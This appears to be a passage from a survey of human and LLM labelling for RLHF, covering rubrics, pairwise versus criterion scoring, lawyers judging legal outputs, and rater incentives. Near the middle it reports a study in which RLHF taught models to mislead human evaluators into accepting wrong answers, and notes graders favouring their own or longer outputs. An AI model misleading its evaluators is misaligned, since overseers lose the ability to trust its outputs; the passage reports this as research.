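Raters can also know which features to look for without knowing that those features break a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether knowing this changes what raters report. They invented four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For example, a meal broke the policy if it was high in sugar, contained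 a lot of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

For each rule, the team collected 2,000 images or comments and recruited separate groups of people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to label them. Feature raters never saw the rule and answered yes or no to whether an item had each of the three features. The researchers recorded a violation if a rater answered yes to any of them. Rule raters read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their judgement. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

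The rule raters found fewer violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. If a feature rater independently makes a false yes judgement on each absent feature 10% of the time, the "any feature" rule produces a false violation 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). This can't explain the whole gap, because the rule raters also reported the individual features less often in 11 of 12 cases.

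The researchers then tested each item separately. The share of items whose violation labels differed significantly between the two conditions ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce significant differences on up to 5% of items, so the figure for comments is weak evidence by itself. The figure for meals is far above what chance would produce, and it rises to 63% among meals on which the feature raters had clearly disagreed.

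Knowing the rule might have changed raters' answers only by adding context, since the same outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but very little for a party. To check this, the team told another group of feature raters the context but not the rule, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap between feature raters and rule raters remained significant in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the feature raters' answers. Two smaller checks also found no significant effect from asking about compliance instead of violation, or from changing whether the judgement or the features came first.

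Balagopalan and colleagues observe that rule raters gave the benefit of the doubt in close cases. One explanation they offer, but did not test, is that wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, whereas a wrong description would only be inaccurate.

The difference carried over into image and text classifiers that the team trained on each set of labels. When tested against rule raters' judgements, the classifiers trained on the feature raters' labels were less accurate and reported too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. Testing this way assumes that the rule raters' judgements are correct, which makes sense for a system meant to reproduce human decisions about rules. The feature raters' labels would be the better standard for a system meant to describe pictures.

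The rules were invented, and nobody was punished for breaking them. A moderator who can suspend a real account might be more lenient still, while a doctor checking medical advice might fail a borderline case. The team also chose items that arguably had at least one of the features, so the set probably had more ambiguous cases than a random sample would.

The experiment suggests that the framing of a criterion could matter as much as its content for the painkiller answers. Suppose an answer advises people with "other conditions" to see a doctor but doesn't name ulcers or kidney disease. A rater asked whether the warning is present might say no, while one asked whether the answer breaks the developer's safety policy might let it pass. Balagopalan and colleagues had people judge items one at a time, so it is unknown whether this carries over to preference labels. A rater comparing two answers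 might be equally lenient towards both, which would largely cancel the effect.

### What a reward model makes of higher agreement

Instructions that raise agreement also widen the gap between reward scores. In the painkiller example, moving the vote for answer A from 73 to 95 in 100 nearly tripled the Bradley-Terry gap, from 0.99 to 2.94. Those percentages were invented, but the hate speech experiment allows a rough estimate from real ratings. If raters had split in the same proportion on every post, the agreement figures would imply majorities of about 85% without guidelines and 97% with them. The logarithm of the odds, which the reward model fits, would double from 1.7 to 3.4.

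At least two different changes in the raters could move the vote for A from 73 to 95 in 100. One is that more of them notice that answer B lacks the warning. Suppose all raters who notice this choose A, and the rest pick at random. If 46 in 100 notice, A gets those 46 votes and half of the other 54, which makes 73. If the rubric raises the number who notice to 90, A gets those 90 votes and half of the other 10, which makes 95. The raters' values haven't changed, and the new labels reflect those values better than the old ones did.

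Raters may instead be deferring to the rubric. All 100 may have noticed the missing warning from the start, with 27 of them caring more about B's tone. If 22 of those 27 follow the rubric instead of their own preference, A again gets 95 votes, but the extra 22 are evidence of what the developer values. Both cases produce the same vote counts, so the developer can't distinguish them by fitting a reward model. The developer could instead ask uninformed raters afterwards whether they had noticed the missing warning, or ask informed raters which answer they would have chosen for themselves.

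Information that contains no scoring criteria can also change raters' labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which a single video about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed people's stated preferences. The paper distinguishes between truthfully informing raters about a system's limits and steering them towards a preferred outcome.

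A rubric mainly widens the score gaps that it covers. If it widened every gap by the same factor, it would do little harm, because the order of the answers would stay the same and the developer could rescale the scores. Suppose that, without a rubric, 73% of raters prefer an answer with a warning to an otherwise identical one without it, and 73% prefer a warm answer to an otherwise identical cold one. A warning and a warm tone are then worth 0.99 points each, and a reward model that adds these values would predict an even split between a cold answer with a warning and a warm answer without one. If the developer gives raters a rubric that mentions only warnings, and the first figure rises to 95%, a warning becomes worth 2.94 points. The cold answer with the warning then leads by 2.94 − 0.99 = 1.95 points, and the model would predict that it wins 88% of the time. A developer who combines safety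 labels from raters who saw a rubric with style labels from raters who didn't can end up with this trade-off without having chosen it.

The wider score gap then affects reinforcement learning. In a common version of RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting behavior. The model that best balances score against penalty gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1 and the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, a gap of 0.99 makes A 2.7 times as likely as B, and a gap of 2.94 makes it 19 times as likely. If β is 0.5, the ratios are about 7 and 361. An answer that more than a quarter of uninformed raters preferred can therefore almost disappear from the model's output.

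### Learning the criteria by applying them

Raters can also learn a rubric better by using it, so labels from the first week of a project may not mean the same as labels from the last. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, followed 25 people who labelled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and fifteen were adolescents, parents and teachers. All had training and definitions of 20 influence techniques from the start. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

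By the end, the raters' average certainty had risen from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and their time per dialogue had fallen from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. But agreement between raters barely changed, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference small enough to be chance. It rose slightly among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and stayed at about 0.29 among the other raters.

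The raters applied almost the same number of technique labels both times (1,821 and then 1,816), but kept on average only 65% of their original choices for each technique. They were fairly consistent on flattery, which has clear signs in the text, and much less consistent on "liking", a vaguer technique that they often replaced with a more specific one. Markiewicz and colleagues think this shows that raters learned to tell similar techniques apart. That is plausible, but the study had no correct labels to compare against, and raters who had developed a habit of using certain labels would show the same pattern.

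The team's test with language models is also inconclusive. Given 30 labelled dialogues as examples, a model matched the raters' labels on the main set slightly better when the examples carried the later labels than when they carried the earlier ones (0.536 versus 0.521 on a scale of overlap from 0 to 1). But the same raters labelled both sets, and they had a question-and-answer session between the first 30 dialogues and the rest. The later labels may have matched better because they followed the same conventions as the main set, whether or not those conventions were right.

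*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a much larger change. When two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time, their scores correlated at 0.678. In the first round, no correlation between raters, positive or negative, had been stronger than 0.24. The two also agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with their own earlier scores, which would happen if both had moved towards a common standard between the rounds. Some of the improvement may be statistical, because raters had at first differed by more than 50 points on some of the texts, and differences that large tend to shrink when texts are scored again.

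### What a rubric does when raters extend, inform or decide

Whether a rubric improves a label depends on which of the three roles described by Coyne the rater has: extension, evidence or authority.

In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers, and a rubric is the natural way to pass on the designers' standard. Labels from raters who know the rubric are better than labels from raters who don't, as long as the rubric expresses what the designers want. If two raters disagree, at least one has misapplied the standard or the rubric has a gap. The designers may overrule either rater, and taking a majority vote loses little. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category, along with two earlier projects. A 2019 project gave raters about 100 example comparisons made by the researchers, and a 2020 project defined a good summary "according to our judgments".

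In the evidence role, the question may be factual, such as whether a stated dose is correct. A rubric can then help by listing what to check, but it does harm if it supplies the answer. Coyne justifies majority voting on such questions with Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that raters judge independently and are each right more often than not. If each of 15 raters is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 95% of the time. If all 15 take their answer from the rubric, their unanimous vote is no more reliable than the rubric. When raters disagree on a factual question, someone is mistaken, and the item may need an expert.

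If the designers want to know what a community thinks, a rubric that defines the right answer defeats the purpose. The instructions can still make the question clear, for example by asking whether most people would find an output offensive. The designers should then record the percentage of raters who objected, such as 60%, instead of a single "offensive" label.

Coyne reads two projects from 2022 as seeking evidence. Anthropic's researchers left the criteria open, hoping to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne criticizes their chat channel, however, for mixing the researchers' judgements with the workers'. DeepMind asked raters whether outputs from its chatbot Sparrow broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", a task Coyne interprets as detecting something objective.

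The reading of Sparrow is open to question. Whether a reply contains financial advice may be a fact, but DeepMind decided to forbid it, so the labels also extend the designers' judgement. Coyne accepts this combination if the designers simply want to track a fact. But the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues found that people asked whether a rule has been violated do not just report features. If Sparrow's raters behaved the same way, they will have let some borderline financial advice through.

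In the authority role, the decision belongs to the raters, and a rubric that ranks the considerations for them takes that decision away. Coyne therefore finds it inconsistent for designers to claim this authority for raters they have calibrated with worked examples or selected for agreeing with them. Designers can still give some guidance, since a judgement about harm must at least reflect a reasonable view of what harm is. Raters who disagree with each other are not making errors, so the developer needs a fair procedure, such as a majority vote, to settle the matter. The result is binding because of who voted and how the vote was conducted. Jury learning, for example, lets a developer specify which groups should determine a classifier's verdict, and in what proportions.

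Developers can also give raters one role and describe it as another. Suppose a company announces that the public chose its chatbot's behavior, but its raters had worked from a detailed rubric written by its staff. The labels would reflect the company's decisions, yet the raters would seem partly responsible for the results. Coyne calls this misattribution and considers it especially serious.

The painkiller answers involve several roles at once. Coyne treats the accuracy of dosage advice as a matter of factual evidence and mostly leaves tone to the designers, who have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. The hardest question is how much weight tone may have against a missing warning. Coyne acknowledges that any system producing a single reward must answer this question, and that designers must again choose among the three roles to answer it. Designers who write the weights into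 the rubric have chosen extension.

### The case for guidelines and the case for leaving them out

Röttger and colleagues call labelling by guidelines "prescriptive" and labelling by personal opinion "descriptive". Guidelines make most sense when an organization already has a policy and wants a model that follows it. For example, a social media company needs posts labelled by its own rules, and raters giving their personal opinions could not reproduce rules as detailed as Facebook's, which ran to 300 pages in a version leaked in 2021. Guidelines also make disagreement useful for quality control, because it points to either a rater's mistake or an unclear passage that the company can fix. If the company publishes its guidelines, outsiders can object to them.

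Guidelines can even bring labels closer to what raters value. When raters disagree only because they interpret "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question. A developer who instead builds a personalized model for each rater is wrongly treating different interpretations of a word as different preferences.

Leaving out the guidelines makes most sense when the developer wants to learn what people think. Röttger and colleagues cite research showing that non-Black raters were more likely to label African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to find random comments toxic. A strict definition of toxicity would have hidden much of this variation. Uninformed raters may also react to something the rubric's writers forgot, such as the need for a warning in answer B.

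Labelling without guidelines is expensive if the aim is to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. One project they describe used 641 raters but covered only 15 examples. Without a standard to compare answers with, it is also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless answer.

Raters still use personal judgement when they have guidelines. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of hate speech labels in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias among raters but did not eliminate it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preference data for reward models, used a structured protocol and still found that some preferences were "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". Raters differed over subtle points of tone and over how informative or safe an answer should be.

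A developer needs to find out why informed raters still disagree. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) propose a method that examines the criteria one at a time. They tested it on sentences from commercial documents. Experts wanted to sort these sentences by the kind of benefit each one claimed (performance, user experience or safety), and had broken each category into three yes-or-no criteria.

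For each criterion, the method first excludes every sentence that no rater thought it applied to. Otherwise a rarely used criterion would look reliable merely because raters agree that it is usually absent. The method then measures how the votes divide on the remaining sentences. If a criterion often splits raters evenly, its boundary is unclear or it involves something on which they legitimately differ. Finally, the method counts how often two criteria apply to the same sentence. If nearly every sentence that meets criterion X also meets criterion Y, but not the reverse, X may be a special case of Y.

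Most of the unstable votes came from a few of the nine criteria. Nearly half of the sentences that met any criterion fell into more than one category, although the experts had intended each sentence to have only one. Rewording the criteria would not remove this overlap, because a sentence can promise both lower costs and greater safety. The experts would have to allow several categories per sentence or decide which takes priority. The vote counts can't show whether a divided criterion is badly worded or contested, so someone still has to read the sentences and talk to the raters.

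Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to commit to one approach, because labels from a half-specified task neither follow a policy nor measure opinion. Coyne's advice to choose separately for each dimension is compatible with this, as long as each question clearly asks raters either to apply a policy or to give their own opinion. A developer who relies on guidelines can't tell from the informed labels alone how the same people would have voted without the rubric, but can ask a smaller group of uninformed raters to judge a sample of the same pairs. If 73% of the uninformed raters and 95% of the informed raters choose answer A, the 22-point difference estimates how much the rubric changed the vote.

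## Scoring each criterion compared with choosing the better answer

Raters can read a rubric and then choose the better answer, or they can score each answer on each criterion and have a formula pick the winner from those scores. With criterion scoring, the formula determines how much each criterion counts, so the same raters can produce different labels under the two procedures.

### From criterion scores to a winner

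In the earlier rubric scores for the painkiller answers, A leads by 4 points on warnings and B leads by 3 on tone. A weighted sum therefore favors B only if tone has more than 4/3 the weight of warnings, and the rater may not know the weights.

A developer who doesn't want to set weights can use Pareto dominance. Under this rule, one answer beats another only if it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. Neither A nor B beats the other, because each is better on at least one criterion. A version of A rewritten in a kinder tone would beat the original.

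Pareto dominance ranks fewer pairs as criteria are added to the rubric. If each answer were equally likely to lead on each criterion, independently of the others, one answer would lead on all three criteria in 25% of pairs, but on all ten in only 0.2%. Scores on real criteria tend to rise and fall together, which makes the drop smaller.

Weighted sums can produce ties between very different answers. For example, if raters only mark each criterion as met or not met, A gets two out of three for meeting accuracy and warnings, and B gets two out of three for meeting accuracy and tone. Ties also become more common as models improve. If answers met each of three criteria 90% of the time, independently, 59% of pairs would tie. A rater who compares two answers and calls them equal has judged the pair, whereas equal totals may only mean that the rubric is too coarse to separate them.

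### Lawyers judging legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause or outlining a reply to a motion. The tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics gave points for good elements and deducted them for faults such as invented material.

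The team needed outputs whose order of quality did not depend on either procedure. For every task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs at three levels by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the procedures from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

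| | Choosing | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the higher-level output won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The percentages are based on individual judgements, and tied rubric scores count as half a win. The team pooled all the judgements on a task before computing the rank correlation. With three levels, the correlation is 1 if the pooled order is correct, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

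Pooling explains why the correlations are so much further apart than the percentages. The lawyers made an average of 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. The actual results were similar. Pooled choices put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 97% of tasks, "good" above "intermediate" on 93% and "excellent" above "good" on 83%. Average rubric scores ordered these pairs correctly on only 53 to 60% of tasks, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. A developer who collects one label per pair would probably see a gap closer to the one between the percentages.

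Yang and colleagues looked for reasons the rubrics did so badly. The total scores varied widely, so the lawyers had not given every output a high score. Removing the deductions made little difference. But when the team compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the remaining quarter, the better output was only slightly more likely to have more points. Between "excellent" and "intermediate" outputs, for instance, the "excellent" one got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

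The rubrics may not have covered what the prompts changed. The team examined 84 items from five rubrics and matched 80% of them to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness, so an output that made the same points with better reasoning might earn no extra credit. The result partly reflects these particular rubrics, and a rubric written around all six qualities might have done better.

The intended order is also open to question. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher-level output in 69 of 100 comparisons of "excellent" with "good" and 67 of 100 of "good" with "intermediate". But GPT-5.4 did this by choosing between outputs, which is one of the two procedures being tested. Lawyers with up to seven years in practice chose the higher-level output about 74% of the time, compared with only 55.7% for those with at least 20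 years. The most senior group was small, but its members may have valued something other than what the prompts produced.

### How much of the advantage came from length

Asking for better work also produced longer outputs. An "excellent" output was typically twice as long as an "intermediate" one, and always picking the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again with the lengths reversed. The team kept the "excellent" output and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, making it longer than the "excellent" output by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the "excellent" output had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The lawyers chose the "excellent" output 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards.

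To estimate the role of length, the team assumed that being longer helped the "excellent" output exactly as much as being shorter hurt it, and that nothing else changed. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, in percentage points:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

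The 66% is not necessarily a bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions. If the lengthened outputs were better as well as longer, the assumption that Q stayed the same is wrong. The lawyers also did not respond to length in a simple way, since in the original data they picked the higher-level output about as often when the length gap was small (64.0% in the lowest quarter) as when it was large (65.7% in the highest).

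Still, the calculation weakens the case for having raters choose the better answer. It implies that if the outputs were equally long, the lawyers would choose the "excellent" one 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The lawyers did not score the lengthened outputs with the rubrics, so we don't know whether scoring each criterion would have made them less sensitive to length.

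### What the lawyers knew when they chose

Each lawyer judged a task by only one procedure, so nobody had seen a task's rubric before comparing its outputs. But most had seen rubrics for other tasks, because they alternated between procedures, and so had a fair idea of what a legal rubric contains. They may have learned, for example, that the rubric writers cared about invented material, and looked for it when choosing.

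Lawyers who scored had the criteria and judged one output at a time, while lawyers who chose saw two outputs side by side without the criteria. Either difference could therefore have produced the result. A third group who read the rubric before choosing would help separate the two effects, and Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics this way in future work.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed one of these differences by giving raters no rubric. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from a dataset released by Anthropic. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged the replies in two tasks at different times. In one, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 for "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined. In the other, they saw both replies and chose the better one or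 said they had no preference. Two students judged each conversation.

The students agreed with each other about as much when they scored each reply (a weighted kappa of 0.38) as when they chose the better one directly (0.40). To make this comparison, the researchers turned each student's two scores into a preference for the higher-scoring reply, with equal scores counting as no preference. The published figures imply that scoring produced fewer contradictions but more ties: two students preferred opposite replies in 14% of cases when they scored and 19% when they chose, while only one of the two had a preference in 32% of cases when they scored and 22% when they chose.

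These results are evidence against the idea that seeing two answers side by side is enough to make labels more reliable. The study could not test whether one task produced more accurate labels than the other, because the conversations had no intended order of quality.

The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time and was the exact opposite 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things. Or the students may have been inconsistent from one occasion to the next, as some PRISM raters were. The study did not repeat either task, so its data can't separate the effect of changing the format from inconsistency.

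### What essay marking adds

Education researchers have compared these procedures for much longer. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people are more reliable at comparing two things than at scoring one on its own. Researchers later applied this to essays in a method called comparative judgement, in which markers repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work and a model such as Bradley-Terry converts their choices into scores.

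Yang and colleagues review literature reporting that comparative judgement is less mentally demanding than rubric marking, can compete with it on labor cost, and can be about as reliable with novices as with experienced markers. It can also pick up qualities that are hard to list in advance, such as persuasiveness. Rubric marking, however, leaves a documented reason for each mark, which a student can learn from or dispute.

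Both methods can produce high agreement, rubrics by restricting what markers pay attention to and comparison by making the judgement easier. In either case, markers may be agreeing on surface features that have little to do with quality. Some researchers guard against this by checking comparative judgements against an outside measure, such as conventional marks in mathematics. Legal work rarely has such a measure, since a strong brief can lose because of the facts or the judge.

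*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the two kinds of label differ on a large collection of school essays. Trained raters had given each essay a single overall score, and other raters had later scored the same essays on criteria such as organization and word choice. The team ranked the essays on those criteria by Pareto dominance and compared the result with the overall scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. With no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

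For three sets of essays, tau was 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681, so the two procedures gave broadly similar orders, with many exceptions. Not all of the difference comes from the format, because different people gave the two kinds of score and the criteria did not match. For example, one overall rubric told raters to ignore writing conventions, which later raters scored as a separate criterion. The researchers also chose Pareto dominance to give a lower bound on agreement.

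### Errors that an overall score can hide

A rater who gives only an overall verdict may never check whether a painkiller answer is true or complete. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used regression to estimate how much different types of error lowered overall scores. One group of crowd workers checked 900 language model outputs for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

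Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the user's request lowered it much less. People may care more about accuracy than this suggests, because only the group checking for errors had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, and those giving overall scores may not have noticed the mistakes. A second experiment showed that the error labels were also incomplete, which could make factual errors look less important than they were.

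In that experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models sound more cautious or more assertive. Crowd workers again checked for specific errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone of the output | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
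| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the outputs became more assertive, the crowd workers reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. The confident tone affected the crowd workers' ratings even though they were asked about accuracy as a separate criterion. If answer B confidently stated a wrong dose, a rater could easily give it full marks for accuracy.

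After checking for errors, the first group of crowd workers also scored each output's overall quality. Their overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than did those of the group that had never seen the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that looking for certain errors makes those errors count for more in the overall judgement.

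Priming is probably only part of the explanation. The primed scores and the error labels came from the same people, so a rater who wrongly believed that a statement was false would both mark an error and lower the score. That would raise the correlation even if the list had no influence. The two groups' average scores differed by no more than 0.13 points for any model, so a developer who looked only at averages would not have noticed that the groups might have based their scores on different considerations.

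*Style Over Substance* (2023) qualifies the finding about accuracy. Models ranked similarly on experts' overall verdicts and on accuracy alone, so raters with more expertise may give accuracy more weight. The same experts, like GPT-4, tended to rate longer answers as more helpful.

Later work strengthened the concern about persuasive wording. Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive, because they compared models with different training histories. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. On a question-answering task, human evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when RLHF used a reward model built for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% when it used a general one. They became more likely to accept wrong answers, often with complete confidence.

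Raters may not know their own overall preferences reliably either. The annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did not notice that the researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. The paper recommends that raters state their criteria before choosing. This would keep the side-by-side comparison and give the developer a record of the raters' reasons, though Hosking's results suggest that naming the criteria could change the choice.

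### LLM graders and the format of a rubric

Developers increasingly give LLM graders the same two tasks. Yang and colleagues tested eight of these graders on the legal outputs, and all eight matched the intended order more often when choosing than when scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate when choosing, at 89.0%, compared with 46.5% when scoring. The 89.0% is weak evidence of legal judgement because always picking the longer output would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) notes that LLM graders comparing two answers are known to favor longer ones unless researchers control for length, to favor their own writing, and to be influenced by the order of the answers.

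A scoring formula can rank outputs wrongly even when the judgements on individual criteria are sound, as happened with another grader, GPT-5.4. It awarded an average of 9.4 points to "intermediate" outputs, 9.9 to "good" ones and 10.3 to "excellent" ones. But it also deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points respectively, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the "excellent" outputs scored lowest. The rubric deducted points for every instance of a fault, and longer outputs have more room for faults. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

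Huynh and colleagues tested whether LLM graders agree more with people when they score each criterion separately, using two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Neither separate nor overall scoring was consistently better. On essays with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.437 with people's. When it scored one criterion at a time, tau ranged from 0.362 to 0.497 across the criteria. Adding three scored examples and some context raised all these figures to between 0.472 and 0.554. But on a set of essays with a simpler rubric, overall scoring already reached 0.695, and scoring one criterion at a time reached at most 0.673.

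Criteria helped least when the graders judged whether an output had followed a user's instructions. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.536 with people's. Huynh and colleagues also split each instruction into yes-or-no questions and calculated the share that an output satisfied. Tau was 0.464 when GPT-4o answered these questions in separate prompts, but only 0.167 when it answered them all in one prompt. The better explanation for this drop is their observation that GPT-4o leaned heavily towards "yes" when it received the questions together. They also suggest that a simple share ignores the different importance of the questions, but that can't explain the drop because the questions were the same in both cases.

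A developer can also test criteria by how well they predict people's choices. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Scores based on the learned rubrics picked the report that people preferred in 65.68% of test pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases. But the limit is higher if the target is the majority verdict. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, and if the rest split two to one, an individual expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time. The learned criteria may therefore leave out more of what the experts valued than the gap between 65.68% and 71.4% suggests.

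## Raters who know how their labels will be checked and used

Most raters in the experiments above had nothing to lose by choosing one answer over the other. Commercial raters often have more at stake, because a developer who checks their labels can withhold pay, award a bonus or remove them from the project.

### Test questions and screening

A common check is the test question, an item that looks like the rest of the work but already has a gold label. The developer's staff mix these items into each rater's queue and drop raters who miss too many. Since raters can't tell which items are tests, they have to treat every item as a possible test. Suppose a rater prefers painkiller answer B, the warm one without the warning, but thinks it 60% likely that the staff chose A. The rater is then more likely to match the gold label by marking A, and the same is true for every similar pair.

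Checking raters' labels against the staff's is useful if the raters' job is to apply the designers' standard, a role Coyne calls extension. If the developer wants to know what the raters themselves think, the same check leads them to guess how the staff would label rather than give their own views.

Test questions also miss raters whose shortcuts happen to give the right answers. A rater who always picked the longer answer would have passed almost any test built from the pairs in the legal study by Yang and colleagues, where the intended winner was nearly always longer. To catch such a rater, the staff need test pairs where the shorter answer is better, as in the painkiller example.

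Screening applies the same kind of test before hiring. In 2022, OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT labeling work partly by whether they agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. This threshold could affect the labels even if no applicant had heard of it. Suppose 73 of 100 applicants prefer A and 27 prefer B, and the test removes 20 of those who prefer B and nobody else. Without anyone changing their mind, A's share rises to 73 of 80, or 91%, and the Bradley-Terry gap grows from 0.99 to 2.3.

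An applicant who knows about the threshold can pass by imitating the researchers, then return to their own taste once hired, unless the checks continue. Short tests are also imprecise. If passing requires at least 15 of 20 answers to match the researchers', an applicant who agrees with them 70% of the time in the long run would pass about 42% of the time, and one who agrees 80% of the time would fail about 20% of the time.

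### Bonuses for matching another rater

Staff have to write the answers to test questions. It is cheaper to pay raters a bonus whenever their label matches another rater's for the same item, but this can reward raters for not reading the items.

Suppose two raters each earn a 10-cent bonus each time their labels match (all figures are invented). A rater who reads both answers picks the better one 80% of the time, and the two raters' errors are independent. The longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. Each rater can either read the answers or choose the longer one without reading. The table gives the average bonus per pair, which is the same for both raters.

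| | Rater 2 reads | Rater 2 picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 reads | 6.8 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Rater 1 picks the longer answer | 5.6 cents | 10 cents |

If both raters read the answers, their labels match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If only one reads them, that rater picks the longer answer, and so matches the other, 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If neither reads them, their labels always match.

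An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Both raters choosing the longer answer is an equilibrium, because a rater who started reading would earn 5.6 cents instead of 10. Both reading is also an equilibrium, but only if reading takes no more than 1.2 cents' worth of a rater's time, because it earns just 1.2 cents more than picking by length.

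The raters can settle on length without talking to each other, as long as each expects the other to think of it. The developer would then see perfect agreement (a kappa of 1), but only 60% of the labels would be right, compared with 80% from raters who read the responses.

Careful raters with minority tastes also lose money. If 73% of the other raters honestly choose A, a rater who prefers B earns an average of 2.7 cents by saying so and 7.3 cents by marking A. If everyone in the minority responds to this incentive, A gets every vote, and the labels no longer limit the size of the fitted gap. A rubric makes coordination even easier, since each rater can expect the others to follow it. This helps a developer who wants the rubric applied, but it also discourages raters from reporting problems the rubric omits.

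### Payments that make honesty pay

Economists have designed ways to pay raters by comparing their labels with one another's, without rewarding them for guessing the most common label. These methods rely on a rater's own judgement being evidence of what others will report.

Suppose raters report whether an answer's warning is missing or present. One answer in five has an obvious omission, which 60% of raters report. For each of the other answers, only 10% of raters report a missing warning, so 20% of all reports are "missing". A rater who finds the warning missing should think it 60% likely (0.2 × 0.6 / 0.2) that the omission is obvious. That rater should therefore expect another rater to report "missing" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. By the same reasoning, a rater who finds the warning present should expect another rater to report "missing" with a probability of only 15%.

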